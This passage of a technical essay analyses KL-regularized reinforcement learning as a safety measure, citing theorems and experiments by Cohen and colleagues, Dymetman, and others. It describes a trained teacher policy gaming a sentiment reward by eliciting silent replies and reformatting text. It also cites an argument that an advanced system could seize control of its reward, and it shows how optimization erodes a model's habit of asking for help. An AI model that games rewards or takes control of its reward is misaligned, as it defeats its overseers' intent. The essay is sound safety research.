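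Limiting the policy's KL divergence from the imitator may not stop it from making rare behaviour routine. If a policy always makes some event happen but otherwise keeps the imitator's relative probabilities, its KL from the imitator is $-\ln q(\text{event})$, where $q(\text{event})$ is the imitator's probability of the event. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the policy always do something that the imitator does once in 22,000 times.

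### Situations that have never occurred before

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealized imitator that learns by Bayes' rule. The imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the human's actions, and gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs start with more weight. It predicts by averaging the programs' predictions, with each program's weight updated according to how well it has predicted so far.

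Take any scoring rule that a program can compute, any event that has never happened before, and any target below the best achievable score. The theorem states that, once the event has happened, some policy beats the target at a KL from the imitator of at most

$$\Delta\ln 2\ \text{nats},$$

where $\Delta$ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the scoring rule, the event and the target. (The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ where the proof supports multiplying, which makes the bound looser but still valid.)

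The proof pairs each program with a modified copy that behaves like the original until the event happens and then switches to pursuing a high score. The copy is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. The two make identical predictions until the event, so data from before it cannot change their relative weight. When the event happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict the human will now pursue a high score. A policy that does pursue a high score then gives its actions at most $2^{\Delta}$ times the probability that the imitator gives them.

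The policy incurs this penalty once. If $\Delta$ were 500 bits, the limit would be 347 nats, or about 0.0003 nats per decision over a million decisions. The policy can also copy the imitator without penalty until a suitable event occurs.

More human data hardly helps. It helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses particular time steps as the new events. For example, step number $10^{100}$ will be new when it comes, and its description is very short.

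The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy is within the budget, so a good enough optimizer with that budget would score at least as well. It does not show that such a policy is harmful. To support the claim of harm, Cohen and colleagues rely on a separate argument that an advanced system could get near-maximal reward by taking control of how its reward is set, and that in some settings only unsafe strategies like this would earn that much.

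All of this holds even when the policy class contains the human policy. The class here contains every computable policy, so it contains the human's if that is computable. The imitator also does very well by forward KL, which totals at most $-\ln w$ over all time if the human policy has prior weight $w$. The excess probability comes from uncertainty about situations where the learner has never seen people act. Watching people after the event would remove this excess, because each ordinary action would count against the programs that predicted a switch, but it would not remove excess caused by a limited policy class. A real language model probably has both kinds, and they look the same in its output probabilities.

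Cohen and colleagues also proved that replacing the KL limit with a limit on total variation would be worse, even with a perfect imitator. Under a total variation limit, the policy that maximizes reward would raise the probability of reward-optimal actions only. With a limit of 0.01, it could take such an action in 1% of cases even if people never do, which a KL limit would rule out. But a language model gives every output some probability, so a KL limit only imposes a penalty of $-\ln q$ on an output with probability $q$, which may be within the limit.

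### A teacher that stops talking

The ideal Bayesian learner cannot be built, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. A policy trained on top of it played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original model played the student. A classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

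The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevented learning. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy with a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. At each token, the network's output set how much of the remaining budget to use.

An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. It also takes up very little space, so a conversation of empty replies can fit in many rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to send empty replies. The student then replied with nothing too, and continuing the pattern used little of the budget because the original model tends to continue patterns. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget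 of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or reliably produce empty replies, but it still used almost all of that budget trying.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total KL budget, which halved the KL per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A developer tracking the average KL per token would see an improvement in both cases.

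GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model over 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model over 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy over 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The judge is weak by current standards, and there were only three training runs for each budget. Cohen and colleagues had discarded a fourth 10-nat run, which earned much less reward. But the preferences are all consistent, and the transcripts show the reason for them.

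Cohen and colleagues also argue that the policy was further from people than from the imitator. They doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, a policy that is always silent must be more than 10 nats from people. This argument assumes that the policy is silent in every conversation. If the 10-nat policy fell silent in only half of its conversations, the human rate would have to be below about one in two billion for silence alone to prove that the policy was more than 10 nats from people. Text from the web also includes blank templates and broken transcripts, so silence may be more common in the training data than in classrooms.

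In the experiment, the reward turned an unlikely but simple pattern into the policy's normal behaviour. The experiment does not test the theorem about new events, and Cohen and colleagues say both the model and the training were too weak for that. The results also don't show whether Mixtral gave silence too much probability because of uncertainty or limited capacity.

### An imitator that underestimates and asks

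Cohen and colleagues propose using a different reference, the cautious imitator that Cohen and Hutter designed. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the human. Suppose there are two plausible models, one in which the driver goes 90% of the time and stops 10%, and another in which the driver goes 70% and stops 30%. The imitator goes 70% of the time, stops 10% and asks the other 20%.

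If the true human policy is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, which is a likelihood-ratio bound with a factor of one. The second part of the split above is then at most zero, so any upper bound on the KL from the imitator also applies to the KL from the human. The human policy stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. If $w$ is one in a million, an $\alpha$ of $10^{-8}$ makes this probability at least 99%.

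The cost is the questions. In a toy problem, the imitator learned to pick restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, with about half a million candidate models. It asked an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or in about 4% of the steps that needed a decision, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The general guarantee is much weaker. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $A$ possible actions, then

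$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le A\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

For two actions and the values above, the right side is about $5\times10^{31}$. The bound proves that asking eventually becomes rare, but it is too large to guarantee this within any useful time.

The reward-trained policy must also be able to ask the human for help. When the imitator's action probabilities add up to only 80%, any policy that always acts has a KL of at least 0.22 nats from the imitator at that decision. If the plausible models agree on no action, the KL is infinite. Nobody has an efficient version of this imitator for large networks. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the plausible set with several separately trained models, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

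The guarantee also needs realizability, which Cohen and Hutter say is often infeasible. They suggest that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes bad events, the imitator will plausibly cause them rarely too. But the best approximation may cause them often. Suppose the class contains only A, B and M from the three-action problem, with equal prior weights. Bayesian learning favours M because it has the lowest forward KL. Even with an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$, A and B typically drop out of the plausible set after about 40 recorded decisions. With only M left, there is no disagreement, so the imitator never asks and takes the harmful action 40% of the time. Pessimism only deals with excess that comes from uncertainty, and here all of it comes from the policy class.

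### When the policy cannot represent its target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what happens when the reward-trained policy is the one with the limited class. The reward is 1 for a valid output, such as a correct answer, and 0 for any other. As $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference with invalid outputs removed and the valid ones kept in their original proportions. If the policy class does not contain the filtered model, strong reward pressure can produce a very different policy.

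Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The policy chooses its third token based only on the second, without access to the first. It can still guarantee validity by always producing the same valid sequence. The table shows the results of exact gradient training for one reference model, whose own outputs were valid about 35% of the time.

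| Reward pressure, $1/\beta$ | Entropy (nats) | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At a pressure of 50, raising validity from 43% to nearly 100% adds about 28 nats to the objective. The penalty for always repeating one typical sequence is only about $\ln 27$, or 3.3 nats, so the objective strongly favours repetition.

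Across eight random reference models, an average of 99.6% of outputs from the policies trained at that pressure were valid, and the policies' average entropy was 0.23 nats. Dymetman compared them with the policy in the same class that has the lowest forward KL from the filtered model. Like the imitator at Minka's two forks, that policy matches how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs. It keeps probability on every valid sequence, but only 43% of its outputs are valid, a little more than the third expected by chance.

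Dymetman treats the collapsed policy as the failure, and by forward KL it is much further from the filtered model than the varied policy is, at 5.86 nats against 0.95. But 57% of the varied policy's outputs are invalid, and the filtered model produces no invalid outputs, so the total variation between them is at least 0.57, not far below the collapsed policy's 0.70. The varied policy may be preferable if an invalid output is a clumsy sentence, but the collapsed one is clearly safer if it is a dangerous command. A moderate pressure of 5 gives a compromise, where the policy is valid at least 97% of the time and still uses three sequences.

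A richer policy class does not remove the problem by itself. When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model, training that started from the reference policy still collapsed under strong pressure. Starting from a policy already trained under moderate pressure greatly reduced the collapse.

### Changing the direction of the penalty

It seems natural to preserve variety by replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this is not enough, because the reward and the penalty together define the target, and the target itself may have little variety. The best policy under a forward penalty is

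$$\pi(a)=\frac{\beta\,q(a)}{\Lambda-r(a)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Under either penalty, two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference. If the imitator has nearly dropped one of two equally good behaviours, perfect training will not bring it back.

When rewards are unequal and the penalty is weak, both targets concentrate on the highest-reward output, but the reverse penalty's target does so much more strongly. Suppose the imitator asks for confirmation 5% of the time, and asking earns 0.1 less reward because it causes a delay. With $\beta=0.01$, an imitator that matched the reverse penalty's target would ask about once in 400,000 times, while one that matched the forward penalty's target would ask about once in 220 times. Both would be serious losses of caution. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen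 and colleagues describe as commonly used, the reverse penalty multiplies the odds against asking by $e^{100}$.

Training can reduce the variety of a model's answers even more than the target policy would. GX-Chen and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model equal rewards for answering "1" or "2", so the target policy would have kept the original model's ratio of the two answers. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually "1", which the original model preferred. Unless the original model almost never answered "2", the training process caused much of this loss of variety.

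The remedy raises the reward of good outputs that are rare in the reference, until the target gives all good outputs equal probability. In many runs, the model then gave the two answers almost equally often. This suits a search for new drugs or proofs, but it is a poor way to keep a model close to human behavior. If the reward scores a bad action as good, the new target makes that action as likely as the most common good one, even if the reference takes it only once in a million times.

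Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, are more optimistic about changing the penalty. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems often makes a model more likely to succeed on the first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. In their tests, models trained with a reverse KL penalty or with none could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their method applies a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty on problems that the original model almost always gets right, using saved correct answers from that model, and no penalty on harder problems. On mathematics and database queries, the method beat a standard baseline for both single and multiple attempts.

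The direction of the KL may not have caused the gains, because the method also changes which problems carry a penalty and rehearses only correct answers, which moves the target towards the filtered model. Models without any penalty also lost abilities, so reverse KL cannot be the only cause of the loss. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty only opposes. Practising old answers may still keep behaviours that a reward would otherwise remove, and it could be tried on refusals and requests for help.

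### Small excess probabilities under a flawed reward

A forward KL penalty does little to stop a policy from adding harmful actions. Suppose a flawed reward gives 1 to a harmful action and 0 to everything else, and $\beta=0.1$. The table shows how often the best policy takes the harmful action.

| Probability in the reference | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 (imitator) | 69% | 90% |
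| One in a million (human) | 2.2% | 90% |
| Zero | 0% | 90% |

The action's rarity in the reference makes no difference under the forward penalty but matters a great deal under the reverse penalty. The imitator's excess is tiny by forward KL, and when the imitator acts on its own, it causes the harm once in 10,000 times. When it is the reference for this reward under the reverse penalty, the harm occurs in 69% of cases, compared with 2.2% if the reference were a perfect copy of people.

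Optimization can also remove the excess. If the reward were 1 lower for the harmful action than for the others, the same reverse KL penalty would cut the imitator's rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 220 million. The dangerous actions are therefore those that the imitator makes too likely and the reward wrongly favours. There may be few of them, but reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary sampling from the imitator, in effect searches for them.

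Training the imitator with reverse KL would help only a little. If people cause an event once in a million times and the reference is a perfect copy of them, a policy that always causes the event has a KL of 13.8 nats from the reference. By the earlier bounds on single events, an imitator with a forward KL of 0.01 nats may cause the event 1% of the time, and using it as the reference reduces the policy's KL to 4.6 nats. An imitator with a reverse KL of 0.01 nats may cause it 0.16% of the time, which gives 6.4 nats. A likelihood-ratio bound of 10 would keep the policy's KL at 11.5 nats or more, but the bound would have to hold for the whole run, because small excesses at each decision multiply.
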